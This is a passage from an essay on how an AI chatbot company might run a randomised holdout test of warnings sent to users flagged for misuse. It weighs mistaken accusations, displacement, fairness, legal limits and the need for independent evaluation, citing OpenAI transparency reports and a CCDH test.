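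Even if a warning clearly reduces repeat attempts, it may not be worth keeping. If repeat attempts fall by four percentage points, 2,300 warnings stop about 92 people from trying again. If half of the warnings are mistaken, 1,150 people are wrongly accused, or about 12 for each person who stops.

The model would have refused most of those repeat requests anyway. If it refuses 95% of them, and each of the 92 people would have tried once more, the warnings prevent about five harmful answers. Preventing five pieces of working malware could justify 1,150 mistaken accusations, particularly if they are mildly worded, but preventing five rude jokes would not. The company could also show the warning only at higher scores and test again.

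### What the test would miss

The test can't rule out displacement, even if departures don't rise. If repeat attempts fall by four points and departures rise by four, displacement may explain the whole improvement.

The test also measures only the effect of seeing a warning, so it misses any effect of knowing that the company sends warnings. For example, someone whose friend got a warning may decide not to ask for malware. That person doesn't trigger the classifier, so they never enter the test.

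Severe harm is usually too rare to measure this way. Suppose one flagged user in 10,000 later carries out a serious attack, and the warning halves that risk. By the same formula, the company would need about 470,000 flagged users in each group to detect the difference, and would have to learn of every attack. With 2,300 people in each group, there would most likely be no attacks in either. The company would have to judge this risk in other ways, such as by having experts study individual cases and test whether a determined attacker can get past the model's refusals.

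### Whether it is fair to withhold a warning

The company needs the test because nobody knows whether the warning helps, and it could do harm, as the Scared Straight visits did. If the company knew that the warning helped, withholding it would be hard to defend. As long as the model gives both groups the same refusal, people who don't see the warning lose only a message that may be useless.

People in the holdout shouldn't lose anything except the warnings. One of them could break a rule repeatedly without hearing about it and then have their account closed. To prevent this, the company should warn them individually before penalizing them for accumulated violations, and still count them in the holdout when it analyses the results. This will make the measured effect slightly smaller, but switching people between groups would ruin the comparison.

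Some messages should never be part of a holdout. The company can't withhold a prior warning or the reasons for a suspension where the Digital Services Act requires them. It also can't withhold the crisis referrals required by the California and New York laws, and doing so would be wrong even where no law requires them. The company can still compare two wordings, or two positions for the same link.

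The company can't ask users for consent at the moment of a flag without telling them about it. A reasonable compromise is to explain in its terms that it tests safety messages, have an independent ethics board review the plan, and agree in advance on which results would end the test early.

### Why outsiders should check

The company has a stake in whether a warning is found to work, since an effective warning is good publicity, though even an ineffective one may be useful in court. Unless the company publishes its analysis plan before testing the warning, it could choose whichever outcome and period looked best.

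Published statistics are a poor substitute for a test. The Digital Services Act requires companies to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In its 2024 report, OpenAI said a new version of its moderation model scored 42% better on an internal measure, which doesn't show how many warnings were wrong. In the 2025 report, OpenAI counted warnings under "Provision of the service Suspension", so readers can't separate users who received a warning from users who lost access.

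Outsiders can find some failures themselves. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the campaign group CCDH created an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's European system. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports. The test was small and concerned the reporting system, not warnings, but it revealed a problem that a company's totals could easily hide.

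Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that ChatGPT's designation will let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI about systemic risks and the measures it takes against them. Other researchers will have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which is of little use for studying warnings in private chats. OpenAI may also argue that a designation as a search engine doesn't cover warnings in the chat function.

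The company has to run the experiment itself, because outside researchers can't create a holdout group after the fact, even with full access to the data. It also needs an outside evaluator who approves the outcome measures beforehand, sees the data for each user, and can publish whatever the result is. OpenAI's independently evaluated trial of deterrent messages appears to have no public results. If companies release only favourable results, even properly randomised trials will make warnings look more effective than they are.
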